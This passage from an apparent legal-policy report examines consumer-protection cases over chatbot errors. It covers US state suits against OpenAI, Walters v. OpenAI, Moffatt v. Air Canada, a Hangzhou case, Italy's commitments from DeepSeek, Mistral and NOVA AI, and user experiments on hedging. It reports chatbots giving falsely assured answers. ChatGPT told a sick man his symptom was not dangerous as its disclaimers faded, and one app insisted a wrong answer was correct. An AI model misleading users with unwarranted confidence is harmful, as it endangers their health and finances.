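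These suits focus on safety even more than Florida's does. Arizona presents its case as one about safety in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. West Virginia alleges that OpenAI misled the public into believing that safety comes first with ChatGPT, according to Schulz's *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). The states also allege that OpenAI led people to think the product undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some of their allegations have little to do with the product's accuracy for consumers. Idaho, for example, refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse."

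This emphasis makes sense for the states. OpenAI has expressly called ChatGPT safe, so they can rely on that statement without having to prove what ChatGPT's tone implies. But a court could rule for them on every point about safety without deciding whether fluent answers imply reliability. Safety and reliability overlap in medical advice. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, and a dangerous medical answer is usually also inaccurate. Such an answer would help disprove a promise of safety, but a wrong answer to a tax question about a home office would not, since hardly anyone thinks of a tax bill as a safety problem.

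OpenAI's public response has also been about safety. The company said "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and the teen version of ChatGPT it introduced in August. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. It also called for rules covering the whole industry and "not just one company." None of this addresses the allegation that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as more reliable than it is.

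A better reply for OpenAI is that the allegations may concern outdated products. Many of the incidents in Florida's complaint involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. All the allegations in the October suits may predate the August changes, according to Fortune, although the states doubt that the current version is less dangerous. If OpenAI has fixed a fault, a court has less reason to order changes, but the court can still impose penalties for past deception.

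That issue may come up first in Florida, which asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion as pending in mid-November. The eight states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT operates, and some also want limits on the development of self-improving models. The cases may also end without a legal ruling. Meta, facing similar consumer protection claims from nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media, agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August.

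### Scott Winters

A private lawsuit describes in much more detail how one person, a 55-year-old Florida pastor named Scott Winters, came to rely on ChatGPT's answers. His lawyers' account is in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI can still contest its allegations.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. He had spent years trying to get doctors to explain his digestive and pelvic problems, and he sometimes asked ChatGPT about them in general terms. In October 2024 he asked why the top of his thigh tended to go numb. ChatGPT listed several possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and told him it was important to consult a healthcare provider.

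By February 2025 the replies had changed. Winters asked whether his prostate test results were typical of one of his conditions. ChatGPT said they were not, without suggesting that a doctor interpret them, and offered him a treatment plan. It then produced a "3-step approach" with diet changes and specific supplements. His lawyers allege that disclaimers became less frequent as his conversations grew longer. He uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and ChatGPT diagnosed a nervous system disorder.

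In the summer of 2025 Winters was having dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. ChatGPT told him that these episodes would not be serious until he had at least eight to ten more. It suggested that he stay in his recliner and limit his movement, which he did. On 13 July he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT told him it was very likely minor and "not something dangerous." Hours later he was in intensive care with blood clots in both lungs. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

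The answer about Winters's groin was a false instance of claim (a), and its meaning is clear without a survey. His lawyers describe the basis for claim (b) when they write that direct, immediate and personal replies created a "veneer of trustworthiness." They also blame the product's agreeable nature and "authoritative tone." Winters had received many replies before the dangerous ones, and the early ones were apparently harmless. A user in that position can judge the product by its earlier replies, but those may have mostly answered easy questions.

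The fading disclaimers matter for claim (c). In October, ChatGPT told Winters to see a doctor, which gave him reason to expect such advice whenever a question needed it. He could then reasonably have taken a later answer without that advice to mean that he did not need a doctor. Specific warnings on some answers can therefore make the answers that lack them more misleading. A company that adds warnings to some medical answers would need to add them consistently, or explain that a missing warning does not mean the user can do without a doctor.

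OpenAI would reply that Winters had plenty of reasons to doubt the product. His relatives urged him to get medical care, and he knew he was using software. That is a serious argument in a private suit, where he has to show that the product caused his injury. His lawyers answer that ChatGPT convinced him that seeking care was unnecessary and might even kill him. A regulator would ask how a reasonable person with a long, unexplained illness would understand the replies, particularly if OpenAI had aimed its health marketing at people like Winters, and would not have to resolve the dispute over what caused his injury.

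### Walters v. OpenAI

The companies' main defence is that they warn users that answers may be wrong. A line under the chat window warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. OpenAI's terms of use tell users not to treat its output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. In May 2025, a Georgia trial court relied partly on such warnings when it rejected a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

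Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarize a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. When he pasted in passages, ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but when he tried again, it produced a summary. The summary falsely described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the group. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that this was untrue, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI.

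Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several independent grounds. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as a statement of fact. He had seen the general warnings, and ChatGPT had told him in the same conversation that it could not read the document. He also had other information about the lawsuit and did not believe the accusation. Cason also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to make mistakes, but she thought this would amount to liability without fault, and she noted OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn people. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual losses.

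The ruling helps companies on claim (a), because the court accepted that a warning can affect whether a chatbot's sentence counts as a factual assertion. But the result depended heavily on Riehl being a professional with the means to check, who had just received a message from ChatGPT that it couldn't do what he was asking. The employee who asked about the spare room received no such message. ChatGPT had partly fulfilled claim (c) in Riehl's case, and a product that gave no hint of its limits would be harder to defend.

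Defamation law protects the person a statement is about, so it matters whether its only reader believed it. An agency enforcing Section 5 asks instead whether the product is likely to mislead a significant minority of reasonable users, and one journalist's skepticism isn't enough to answer that. The agency doesn't have to prove negligence or actual losses, so two of the grounds on which OpenAI won the defamation case would not apply. American defamation law requires fault largely because the First Amendment does, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

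The ruling does little to help either side on claim (b). OpenAI's work on reducing errors shows that it took care, but a careful company can still exaggerate how well its product performs. OpenAI's position in court is also in some tension with its marketing. It persuaded a judge that a reasonable reader would not take ChatGPT's summary as fact, and three months later Altman compared a new model to a team of experts. The two positions can be reconciled, since experts make mistakes too, but people pay experts because they can normally take what they say as fact.

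### An airline's chatbot and a false promise

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia reached the opposite result. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which said that the reduction was not available after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

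Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have read the correct policy by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

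*Moffatt* supports claim (a), because the tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as the company's own statement and held the company to it. It is also evidence that accurate information one click away doesn't necessarily cure a wrong answer. But the chatbot was describing Air Canada's own fares, on which the airline is an authority, whereas OpenAI has no such authority over the tax code. The case therefore applies most directly to a bank, shop or airline whose chatbot describes the company's own terms, and to OpenAI only when ChatGPT answers questions about itself.

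The tribunal also had no general disclaimer about AI errors to consider. The airline relied instead on a link to the correct policy, and Moffatt's exchange took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The decision does not bind other courts, and it does not support claim (b), because Moffatt needed to prove only one false statement and could have won even if the chatbot had been right 999 times out of 1,000.

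A case in China's Hangzhou Internet Court, reported in January 2026, involved a more extreme statement. A user asked an AI app about a college and got wrong information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the app's replies repeated that the information was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and even suggested suing in the Hangzhou court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

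The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, and that the promise did not express the company's intention. It also declined to hold the company liable without fault, as it could be for a defective product, so the user had to prove negligence and harm. The company had warned users that its output might be inaccurate and had taken technical steps to improve accuracy, such as having the model look up sources. The user had not shown that the error caused any real loss.

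This weakens claim (a) in private suits over general-purpose chatbots, but the reasoning about the promise doesn't apply well to consumer law. A contract requires that the company meant to be bound, but deception depends on what a consumer would understand. Few reasonable people would believe that a chatbot can commit its maker to pay 100,000 yuan. However, its insistent false assurance might mislead many into believing that the answer had good grounds, and they might stop checking.

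The Hangzhou court also set a stricter standard for warnings than the outcome suggests. It expected companies to explain the limits of their products clearly and prominently, and to warn users immediately in certain situations where their major interests are at stake. A standing warning under the chat window was enough for a question about a college campus, but by that standard it might not have been enough for Winters, who was deciding whether to go to a hospital.

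### What "can make mistakes" leaves open

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is true whether the chatbot errs once in 1,000 answers or once in four. It contradicts the belief that the product is always right, which few adults hold, but not claim (b), that the product is usually right. Readers may still assume whatever error rate their experience suggests. Suppose the employee with the spare room thinks that ChatGPT is right 98 percent of the time on tax, and the real figure is 75 percent. The warning is consistent with both figures, so it does not correct the employee's mistake.

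The warning is a good reply to claim (a) when a user says that the company guaranteed every answer. It helps less when the user is looking at one precise answer, because it does not identify which answers are wrong. The employee could accept that some answers contain mistakes and still reasonably think that an answer with a rate, a cap and filing instructions was not one of them. A user can follow the warning fully only by checking every important answer, which removes much of the reason for asking. Experiments can test whether people do check.

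For claim (c), "check important info" at least hints that the product will not do the checking itself. A plainer notice would state that ChatGPT may sound as sure when it is wrong as when it is right. Anthropic's warning that inaccurate answers may appear accurate comes closer, but it is in the terms of service.

The timing of a warning also matters. Florida complains that OpenAI's advertisements carry no warning, so people drawn in by an advertisement see one only once they reach the product. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. OpenAI can respond that ChatGPT is free to try, so users see the notice long before they pay. This is a fairly strong response for subscriptions, but ChatGPT's first answer can harm a free user.

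Florida case law may offer OpenAI some help. In *Mac-Gray Services v. DeGeorge* (2005), a Florida appeals court rejected a deceptive-practices claim over an oral statement that the later written contract contradicted. OpenAI could argue that its terms of use similarly correct what its advertisements imply. But a term saying that output may be inaccurate does not contradict an advertisement suggesting that output is usually accurate. Also, the parties in *Mac-Gray* had negotiated a commercial lease, whereas Florida describes ChatGPT's terms as take-it-or-leave-it.

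Warnings probably help OpenAI most against the unfairness charge. Florida alleges that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm from ChatGPT's unreliability. A notice telling them to check important information is direct evidence that they can, at least when checking is easy. The argument is much weaker when ChatGPT itself has advised against checking, for example by telling a user that they don't need an accountant or telling a sick man that his symptom is not dangerous.

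A warning can also help the state. Florida's case for penalties depends partly on what OpenAI knew, and OpenAI cannot easily deny knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes when it displays a notice saying so. A court should be reluctant to give the notice much weight as evidence of knowledge, since companies would then be safer if they warned nobody. Internal error rates would be much better evidence. If OpenAI had measured how often ChatGPT gets tax questions wrong, found the rate to be high, and still told users only that it "can make mistakes," the vagueness of the warning would become part of the case against OpenAI.

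## Italy's cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI

In the American cases, OpenAI argues in its defence that it warned users. In the spring of 2025, Italy's competition and consumer authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), opened cases against three chatbot companies because their warnings about hallucinations were poor or missing. It did not accuse any of them of overstating how accurate their chatbots were.

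The companies were DeepSeek, from China; Mistral AI, a French company whose chatbot is Le Chat; and ScaleUp, a Turkish company whose app, NOVA AI, gives users access to other companies' chatbots. All three offered commitments. Between December 2025 and April 2026, AGCM made these binding and closed the cases without ruling on whether any of the companies had broken the law.

### What users saw at first

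DeepSeek's users saw one line in the chat window, "AI-generated, for reference only," according to AGCM's *PS12942* (2025), the notice that opened the case. The line was in English even when the question and answer were in Italian. The homepage and the registration and login pages carried no warning. DeepSeek's terms of use stated that answers "may contain errors or omissions," but they were also in English, behind a link at the bottom of the homepage. DeepSeek later pointed out that answers on medical, legal and financial subjects carried a second line, which also described the response as "for reference only."

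AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025), a resolution by Italy's communications regulator, includes AGCM's charges against Mistral. Le Chat had no warning in its chat window, on the website or in the app, that its answers could be wrong. A page in Mistral's help centre said that Le Chat could "occasionally respond with incorrect answers or facts," but desktop users had to go through four screens to reach it, and it seemed to exist only in English and French.

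NOVA AI gave its users even less warning about hallucinations. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026) records that AGCM found no mention of them in the chat window, the app store listing or the terms and conditions. AGCM inferred that NOVA could hallucinate because the chatbots it relied on warned their own users about errors. It also accused ScaleUp of describing the product confusingly. The company advertised a "revolutionary" chatbot, but people considering a subscription could not easily tell which companies' models they would get or what NOVA added to them.

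### Why AGCM considered the risk essential information

AGCM opened all three cases under Articles 20, 21 and 22 of the Italian Consumer Code. Article 20 contains the general ban on unfair commercial practices and implements Article 5 of the UCPD. Articles 21 and 22 cover misleading actions and misleading omissions, implementing Articles 6 and 7 of the directive. However, AGCM's reasoning about hallucinations concerns omission.

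An omission only matters under the directive if it is likely to affect a transactional decision. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, but AGCM relied on Italian case law to treat choosing it over a competitor as a transactional decision. In a 2019 case about the collection of used clothes, an administrative court in Rome had held that the definition doesn't require a payment, a standard contract or even direct dealings between the consumer and the business. In another ruling that year, the same court found it irrelevant that a service was free, because the provider's website could still "hook" consumers.

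AGCM argued that people who aren't told about hallucinations choose the chatbot in the mistaken belief that they can fully rely on its answers. It considered the omission especially serious because people can use a general-purpose chatbot for almost anything, including questions about health, money and law. The same mistaken belief could then affect what they do after reading an answer.

The law firm BDK Advokati highlights that last point in *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*. It matters for the employee with the spare room, whose loss came from filing a tax return rather than from choosing a chatbot. AGCM used such later decisions to show how much the initial choice to use a chatbot matters. It did not say that they are themselves transactional decisions, so a similar case over bad tax advice would still have to rest on that initial choice.

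AGCM called DeepSeek's existing disclaimer too generic to tell an average consumer clearly and immediately that answers might be false. A user could read "for reference only" to mean that an answer is unofficial, or that the company accepts no responsibility for it, without realizing that the chatbot may have invented a tax rule. AGCM did not accept the terms of use as a substitute because they did not appear on the first screen and users had to look for them.

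### A case that needed no claim

An American regulator bringing the same case under Section 5 would first have had to find a false impression. That would have been difficult, because DeepSeek told AGCM that it did no advertising in Italy beyond posting news on its X, Discord and LinkedIn accounts. With almost no slogans to interpret, the regulator would have had to find claim (b), that the product is usually right, in the answers themselves. AGCM did not need to show that DeepSeek had conveyed anything about its reliability, and it did not discuss how fluent or assured the answers sounded.

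AGCM's argument still depends on what users believe, so the two approaches are closer than they seem. AGCM assumed that uninformed users think the answers are fully reliable, but its opening notice cites no survey showing that they do. Without a survey, an FTC lawyer would risk losing, as the agency did in *Leonard Porter*, but a European authority has more freedom to rely on its own judgment.

The belief that AGCM described is also stronger than claim (b), because someone who fully relies on a chatbot accepts claim (a), that this answer is true, for every answer it gives. The remedy was simple because one sentence saying that answers may be wrong contradicts that belief. Like ChatGPT's notice, however, that sentence does not contradict claim (b).

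An omission case also requires someone to decide how much information is enough, whereas a company found to have made an implied claim has to stop making it or correct it. If users need to know that a chatbot makes mistakes, they arguably have a greater need to know how often and on which subjects. The DeepSeek and Mistral decisions do not discuss error rates, and AGCM did not explain why a general warning was enough. It might have thought that no reliable figure existed, or that a chat window had no room for one.

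### What the companies promised

AGCM (2025) accepted DeepSeek's commitments in decision no. 31784 of 16 December 2025. AGCM (2026) accepted Mistral's on 17 February 2026, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that it accepted ScaleUp's on 21 April. The table gives the notices in translation.

| | DeepSeek | Mistral (Le Chat) | NOVA AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent notice in the chat | "AI-generated content. Always verify the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers"; in the app, "Possible errors in the answers" | "AI answers may not be accurate," with an instruction to verify them |
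| When the notice is in Italian | When the user writes in Italian | When the browser or app is set to Italian | When the user's IP address is in Italy |
| At registration | The same warning, above the sign-up button | A link to the terms, which open with a warning | The same warning |
| Extra notice on medical, legal and financial answers | Yes | None promised | None promised |
| Promise to reduce hallucinations | Yes | No | No |
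| Time to carry out | 90 days | Four months to translate the website; the rest already in place | 60 days |
| Time to report to AGCM | 120 days | 120 days | 90 days |

All three notices link to terms of service in Italian. AGCM said it preferred DeepSeek's new line to the old one because the new line is in the user's language, includes an instruction to "always" check, and explicitly mentions inaccuracies. AGCM also considered the new line's color, font and size.

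Mistral chose a different trigger for the Italian text, the browser's language. Mistral AI's *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, the form setting out its commitments, explains that choosing the language from what people type would conflict with the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible, and would keep changing the screen for people who write in several languages. These reasons are sensible, but an Italian who keeps a browser in English and writes to Le Chat in Italian will see an English warning, the same mismatch for which AGCM had criticized DeepSeek.

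DeepSeek's extra notice is the only one tied to the subject of a question. It appears at the end of answers on medical, legal or financial matters and says that AI generated the response and that the user should check its accuracy. If the employee with the spare room had been asking DeepSeek in Italian, the notice would presumably have appeared directly under the false deduction, which is much better timing than a terms-of-service page. But it also appears under correct answers on these subjects, so it cannot help users tell which answers are wrong. It also depends on DeepSeek's software recognizing that a question is sensitive. If the software fails to do so, the absence of a notice could falsely reassure the user, as ChatGPT's fading disclaimers may have reassured Scott Winters.

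Mistral's new terms include a warning that output may be "occasionally" inaccurate and that its products are not authoritative or infallible sources of information. The word "occasionally" implies that errors are uncommon, which is close to claim (b), and Mistral would need evidence for it under the American substantiation doctrine. AGCM accepted the wording without mentioning any evidence.

ScaleUp also agreed to rewrite its homepage. The new subtitle describes NOVA as a single interface to several AI models, "delivering efficiency of use through aggregation." AGCM said in its press release on the three cases, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), that NOVA gives access to several chatbots but does not aggregate or process their responses. The two descriptions are consistent if "aggregation" refers to the models and not to their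 answers, but a customer could easily miss the distinction. A customer who thought NOVA compared several chatbots' answers before replying would have a reason to trust it more than any one of them.

### DeepSeek's promise to hallucinate less

Only DeepSeek promised to change its product as well as its notices. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025) describes a plan covering three stages. Before the main training, DeepSeek filters out low-quality text, since a model that learns from unreliable material will repeat it. In later training, it uses specially written questions and answers and a reward model, which is software that scores the chatbot's replies so that training can favor the better ones. The reward model gives hallucinations a low score. Once the chatbot is in use, it can search the internet and give priority to authoritative sources.

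The second stage could reduce the incentive to guess that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes. If a false answer scores worse than "I don't know," training should make the model give that response more often when it lacks the answer. This would bring the product closer to meeting claim (c), that it would say if it did not know. But DeepSeek did not promise to reward such admissions, and a reward model that penalizes only the errors it can detect may leave many others uncorrected.

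It is also hard to tell how much of the plan was new, because DeepSeek writes that it "has built" the questions and answers, "has optimized" the reward model and "has implemented" the search strategy. It names four types of hallucination (search, rewriting, legal and behavioral) without defining them, and gives no target or current error rate. AGCM expected the measures to lower the number of hallucinations on average and in absolute terms, but PPC Land points out that DeepSeek has to report only that it carried them out, not that errors fell. AGCM could have asked for DeepSeek's results on a fixed set of Italian questions before and after the changes.

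AGCM called the promise an experiment in the self-correction of AI models, but considered the new notices sufficient without it. The promise is therefore a weaker precedent. Another company could reasonably conclude that AGCM expects only a clear banner in the right language, and Mistral's case two months later supports that conclusion.

### What the closures left undecided

Article 27(7) of the Consumer Code allows AGCM to close a case by accepting commitments, unless the practice is manifestly unfair and serious. None of the three companies paid a fine, and ScaleUp stated that its commitments were not an admission of liability. The commitments last indefinitely. If a company breaks them, AGCM can impose a fine of 10,000 to 10 million euros, and for repeated breaches it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. It can also reopen a case if the facts change or if it accepted the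 commitments based on incomplete or misleading information.

A fine of ten thousand euros is trivial for an AI company, though the maximum would hurt a small one. Collecting a fine from DeepSeek could be difficult because the company has no offices outside China. AGCM had trouble even reaching it. The authority sent its opening notice in April 2025, received no confirmation of delivery, and published the text in its bulletin in June. DeepSeek asked to see the case file in late August and proposed its first commitments in September.

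Like the FTC's consent orders, these decisions bind only the companies that made the promises. GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, notes this about the DeepSeek decision but still sees the case as a clear signal to other providers. ADVANT Nctm's *Generative AI and “hallucinations”* (2026) concludes that companies must pay attention to how they communicate the risk of error, as well as to the errors.

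AGCM left several of the companies' legal arguments unanswered. Mistral argued that Italian consumer law did not cover Le Chat when AGCM examined it in April 2025, because the company began actively offering the service in Italy only on 29 May, through a partnership with the telecoms company Iliad. Before then, the website was accessible from Italy, as it was from everywhere else. If a court accepted that argument, a company could put a chatbot online in Italian and avoid Italian consumer law until it started marketing there.

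Mistral also argued that Le Chat's answers usually advised people to verify the information or consult a professional when the subject called for it. This is a better defence than a banner, because the advice is specific and comes with the answer. If Le Chat did this reliably, claim (c) would be at least partly true of it. Mistral's published commitments don't include a figure for how often Le Chat gave such advice, and AGCM did not test this in its decision.

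### Do consumers already know?

Mistral's most general defence was that everyone knows AI systems hallucinate. ScaleUp developed this argument in its *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, saying that people have learned the technology's limits through the spread of ChatGPT and similar products, so anyone who chooses to use a chatbot can reasonably be presumed to know that it can make errors. It added that NOVA's typical user is more sophisticated than ChatGPT's, because NOVA combines several models, and that AGCM should judge the case by that kind of user.

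The second part of the argument is weak. The directive lets an authority consider the average member of a particular group only if the company aims its practice at that group. NOVA's marketing seems aimed at beginners. Its website introduced it as "Your AI Assistant," and its app store listing advertised software that understands questions and replies like a human.

Under *Compass Banca*, the average consumer has general knowledge, which by 2025 plausibly included knowing that AI makes mistakes. If so, leaving out a warning would be unlikely to change anyone's decision, and AGCM's case would fail on that point. AGCM could reply that DeepSeek's Italian users included people trying a chatbot for the first time, but the legal test concerns the average consumer, not the least informed one.

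This defence also exposes a problem with the remedy. The more people already know that chatbots make mistakes, the less they learn from a banner saying so.

AGCM called the risk of hallucinations essential to the choice between DeepSeek and its rivals. But every chatbot hallucinates, and Mistral's new notice is almost the same as the one under ChatGPT's chat window. A warning that appears on every product cannot help anyone choose between them, though it could still help someone decide whether to use a chatbot at all, or whether to check its answers with an accountant. Error rates measured in the same way for each product would be far more useful for choosing between them.

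AGCM judged the new banners by their wording, language and appearance. Neither the DeepSeek nor the Mistral decision mentions a test of whether people notice the banners or check more answers because of them, and experiments on warnings give some reason to doubt that they do. If the banners change little, they may mainly benefit the companies, which can now say that an authority has approved the wording of their warnings. That would be a strong argument for Mistral if an Italian user sued over a false answer.

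AGCM's approach is still defensible. The measures put little burden on the companies, and they gave Italians who could not read English a warning they could understand. AGCM obtained the measures from DeepSeek about eight months after opening the case, whereas the American states suing OpenAI may wait years for a ruling. AGCM also needed no new legislation. In BDK Advokati's view, the EU's AI Act would not itself have obliged DeepSeek or ScaleUp to tell users about hallucinations.

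### The dispute with the communications regulator

Italian law required AGCM to ask the communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion because the companies offered their services over the internet. AGCOM refused to give one in all three cases. In *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), on DeepSeek, AGCOM maintained that the case belonged to its own field, the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online intermediaries such as platforms and search engines.

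AGCOM reasoned that DeepSeek works like a search engine built on generative AI. It searches websites of all kinds, combines the results with information from its training, and returns a single answer instead of a list of links. According to the preamble to the AI Act, a chatbot that searches the web this way can count as an online search engine. AGCOM therefore reserved the right to take action itself.

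AGCM disagreed and went ahead. It pointed out that DeepSeek searched the web only when the user turned that function on, and sometimes not even then. To illustrate the difference, AGCM asked Google and DeepSeek "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?"). Google returned results about a song by the singer Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. Chatbots also write poems and solve mathematics problems, which involve no search.

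AGCM's legal arguments were stronger. A search engine under the DSA must be an intermediary service, one that transmits or stores other people's information, and AGCOM had not shown that DeepSeek was one. The DSA also leaves consumer law in force. AGCM cited a 2018 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that the UCPD is displaced by other EU rules only where those rules impose incompatible obligations and leave companies no discretion. A company can comply with both a transparency duty under the DSA and a duty to warn about hallucinations.

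The dispute affects which country supervises a provider and who is responsible for a false answer. The DSA mostly assigns supervision to the country where a provider is established, so on AGCOM's view a case against Mistral would probably have belonged to France. A search engine points to what other people have written, and the International Center for Law & Economics compares chatbots to search engines when it argues that chatbots' answers are protected expression. AGCM describes the model as composing its reply from what it learned in training, which makes it easier to treat the answer as the company's own product. That description fits less well when a chatbot searches the web for most factual questions.

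No court has settled the disagreement. AGCOM has asked for a new agreement between the two authorities to define their roles, and until they reach one, a chatbot company in Italy could face separate demands from both.

### Compliance, and the rest of Europe

All of the deadlines had passed by the autumn of 2026. In its April press release, AGCM described the permanent notices as already in place, and Mistral had introduced nearly all of its measures before AGCM accepted them. It is unclear whether AGCM has since checked the websites and apps itself. Anyone in Italy can check the notices by opening the chat window, but DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations would be much harder to verify, because without a starting figure nobody can show that the rate fell. Even if it did fall, the cause might be a newer model that DeepSeek would have released anyway.

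Consumer authorities elsewhere in the EU and in the United Kingdom do not seem to have brought comparable cases yet. PPC Land describes the Italian decisions as among the first in which an EU country's authority has made the disclosure of hallucinations a binding obligation. Italy's data protection authority had ordered DeepSeek to block Italian users in January 2025, but it relied on privacy law, not on the accuracy of the answers.

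Other authorities could follow Italy without new laws, because Article 7 of the UCPD applies throughout the EU. In Germany, a private association such as the Wettbewerbszentrale, which sued Tesla over the name "Autopilot," could bring a similar case in court. Unless the parties settled, the judge would have to decide whether a missing or vague warning about hallucinations is unlawful, a question AGCM left open. The United Kingdom has replaced its version of the directive with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which also prohibits misleading omissions. Under that act, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court. For a large AI company, that maximum would far exceed Italy's limit of 10 million euros.

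## Experiments on what users infer from fluent answers

AGCM and the FTC both made assumptions about what chatbot users believe, without citing a survey. Researchers have run many experiments on how people judge chatbot answers, but mostly to improve the products, so the results only partly fit the questions a court would ask.

### How accurate people think an answer is

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each of them 40 exam or trivia questions with a language model's answers. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 of them saw the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

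Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right answer higher about 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which ordinary users never see, ranked the right answer higher in 75 to 78 percent of such pairs. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

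In a second experiment, with another 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. For one model, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version 34. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. The length of the three-paragraph answer about the spare room probably makes it seem more credible too, although it has nothing to do with whether the deduction applies to employees.

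Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. This weakens the evidence that people overestimate the models' accuracy, because a participant who expected 85 percent accuracy would look overconfident in this test even if 85 percent was a fair estimate for everyday questions. The models are also several generations old. The finding that people struggle to spot the wrong answers depends less on the average difficulty of the questions.

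Following the model was also often sensible. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the same answer as the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that the wording misled anyone.

### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether expressions of doubt in an AI's answers change what people do. In September 2023, 404 American online workers each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real Microsoft Copilot replies, and half of them were wrong. For two of the groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge,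 either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so participants could not use them to judge whether an answer was right.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, general hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
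| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made a statistically significant difference on all four measures compared with no hedges, but general hedges made no significant difference on any. People without AI did best, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time. About 93 percent of them reported searching the internet for a typical question, compared with 19 percent of those who saw unhedged AI answers.

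On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its unhedged answers were right only 33 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for people without AI. Within the group that saw first-person hedges, adding a hedge raised accuracy from 44 to 52 percent when the AI's answer was wrong and lowered it from 92 to 89 percent when the answer was correct. Even random hedges improved accuracy overall here, but in a product that is right far more than half the time, they would fall mostly on correct answers, where they lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues advised regulators against blanket requirements until there was more research.

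The drop in willingness to use the product would help a regulator show materiality. If "I'm not sure" makes people less inclined to use a chatbot, leaving such words out probably helps sell it. The drop also gives companies a commercial reason to omit them.

These experiments don't quite isolate the effect of an assured tone, because a hedge adds a warning. A deception case would have to show that confident wording adds a false assurance, which requires comparing a confident answer with a neutral one. A table in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) comes closer to that comparison. In a simulated trivia task, people relied on 4 percent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 68 percent of those that began "I would answer it's," and 96 percent of those that began "I am certain it's."

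The fairly neutral phrase and the certain one differ by 28 percentage points, about the size of the effects in the *ECM BioFilms* survey on biodegradable plastic. But the samples were probably small, since the percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be if 25 people had judged each phrase. Chatbots also seldom say they are certain. The reply about the spare room only stated a rate and a cap, so its effect on users might be closer to that of "I would answer."

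### Banners and confidence displays

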